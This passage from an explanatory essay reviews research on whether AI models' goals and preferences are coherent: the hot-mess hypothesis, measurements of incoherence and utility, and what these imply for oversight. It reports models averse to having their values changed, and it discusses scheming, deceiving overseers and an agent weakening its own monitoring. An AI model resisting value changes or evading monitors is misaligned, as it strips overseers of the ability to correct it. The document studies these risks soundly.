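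A commenter on Ngo's post objected that an agent with three values has no reason to adopt a fourth that summarises them. It could use the summary as a shortcut and keep checking it against the original three. Ngo replied that separate values often give no clear answer when they conflict, so a capable mind would want to repair them, and the repair could change them. To do that checking, the commenter's agent would also need an accurate record of its original values, which a network may not have if its values exist only as reactions to particular situations.

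### The hot-mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed in an essay that smarter agents tend to behave less coherently. Acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex. In a survey for the essay, one group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent.

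The survey is weak evidence. Anthropic describes the respondents as experts, but Jakub's *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes them as the essayist's friends. A commenter in a later LessWrong discussion also pointed out that the survey questions mixed at least two meanings of coherence.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that included Sohl-Dickstein, measured incoherence instead. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

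error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. The table shows both for a question with four options. It uses squared error, one of three versions of the measure that gave the researchers similar results. Each answer counts as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others.

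| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread evenly over all four options | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all from 2025. In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median were more incoherent than the rest but about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, and it slightly reduced incoherence in all but Sonnet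 4.

Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion weights, were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their incoherence stayed level or rose, but that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

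Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their strongest evidence is the finding about length, which holds across models and tasks. The inference about goals is weaker, as the last row of the table shows. A model that sabotaged one run in ten, always in the same way, would score 0.9 for incoherence and look like a hot mess. A LessWrong critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, adds that a rock counts as perfectly coherent by this measure, and that the study largely assumes models don't deceive their testers.

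The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that training had not rewarded the wrong thing on them. They worry that if training does reward the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate, because a more capable model would get better at whatever its training had rewarded.

### Do preferences become more coherent?

Evidence that values do become more coherent comes from asking models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ:

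P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here Φ turns the scaled difference into a probability, so a difference of zero gives 50 per cent and a large positive difference gives almost 100 per cent. If one set of utilities predicts most choices, the preferences are close to a single consistent ranking.

A utility function fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples were cyclical, meaning that the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Independent coin flips would make a quarter of triples cyclical. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

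Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Larger models were also more averse to having their values changed, though Mazeika and colleagues stress that this does not show that models resist actual changes.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices, and that a better test is whether the values extend to new cases. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes. A model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. On average, this held across all seven versions for only 59.5 per cent of the outcomes. The models could distinguish better versions from worse ones, since they picked the better of two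 versions 97.3 per cent of the time.

Size did not reliably help. The table gives the percentage of curves without a dip for three sizes of one OpenAI model.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |

This test is harsh because each point on a curve rests on 20 answers, so a single changed answer can produce a dip. It is also lenient because a flat curve passes, even if the model ignores the improvements altogether. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, and its average curve was notably flat. The GPT-5.4 models showed a significant upward trend less often with reasoning than without. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore reflect flatter curves.

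*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' preferences change with the task. Five models were given the same choices among 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but in none of them when given no context.

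Together, these results suggest that models rank very different outcomes consistently, such as saving lives above receiving money, but have much less stable preferences between outcomes of similar value. Mazeika and colleagues may have found so few cycles because few random triples from a list of 500 varied outcomes would consist of outcomes of similar value. Shard theory would lead us to expect the shifts between contexts, but Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether the preferences themselves changed or only the models' guesses about what the user wanted. All three studies rely mainly on what models say they would choose, which may differ from what the models do as agents.

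### Consequences for oversight

If one mechanism held a system's goal, researchers could look for it, read it and change it. In the maze, they would find the part that represents "red" as the target and replace it with "door". Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board similarly changed its moves, and researchers have found plans they could read and edit in a network that plays Sokoban. Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias fell even in scenarios outside the training data. We would expect this if the preferences had a shared source, but the result does not show where in the network that source would be.

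With a single mechanism, a wrong goal would direct all of the system's abilities. The goal could also persist in situations that no tester had tried, including ones where the system could act without supervision. Running the system again would not help, because it would pursue the same goal each time.

Many separate influences on a system's behaviour would be harder to inspect and correct than a single one. If they overlap, a behaviour could survive an edit to one of them, just as Llama3-8B still solved many additions after losing a rule that covered them. Testing would also be less informative, since a system that behaves well while writing an essay may behave differently while writing code. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that safety guarantees from one context give limited assurance in another. Looking for anomalies may suit such a system better than looking for its goal, but researchers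 have not yet worked out how to detect them.

Scattered influences would make mistakes more random, and random mistakes are easier to catch because a second run may not repeat them. If each run is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three runs is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance but left bias unchanged. Repeated runs work better for answers than for actions, because an agent often can't undo an action.

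The other advantage is that long-range scheming may be harder to sustain. A system that behaves well now in order to do something else later must keep that aim through many situations where it has no immediate use. An influence that is active only in particular contexts would be inactive in most of those situations. Ngo similarly suggests that training may discard a hidden goal that rarely affects behaviour, because it is simpler for the AI to be motivated directly by the values it acts on. But Ngo also warns that an AI might merge its values only after it meets a new situation, so earlier good behaviour would not rule out a later change.

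It can be difficult to tell from a single incident which kind of failure has occurred. For example, if an agent treats a routine instruction as permission to weaken the monitoring it runs under, it could be pursuing an aim that the monitoring obstructs, or it could just be too persistent in finishing its task.

### Goals made of rules

A system made only of narrow rules could still scheme, because enough simple parts can produce any behaviour. Finding that a model's neurons implement heuristics therefore gives no assurance about its goals. Jakub makes a similar objection to the hot-mess theory, arguing that what matters is how much influence a system exerts on its environment, whether or not it is coherent.

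However, the reply shows only that rules can add up to a goal-directed system. Whether training produces one depends partly on how organised the rules are. Hubinger and colleagues contrast plants, which carry out heuristics that evolution selected, with people, who also plan and so could build things entirely new to evolution, such as computers. Unconnected rules can deceive an overseer only in situations that resemble those where the rules formed. To deceive one in a new situation, a model would need some way of combining rules to serve an aim. This limit is less reassuring for a model trained on human writing, because its training text contains many examples of people deceiving each other.

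Researchers could look for that organisation with the method used to find Llama's shared adder, in which copying a sum from a calendar question into an ordinary addition problem changed the answer. They would find directions in the network that seem to carry an agent's aim in one task, alter them, and run the agent on unrelated tasks. If its behaviour changed in every task as the new aim predicts, the tasks would share one mechanism. If it changed only in the original task, the agent's aims would be closer to a set of shards.
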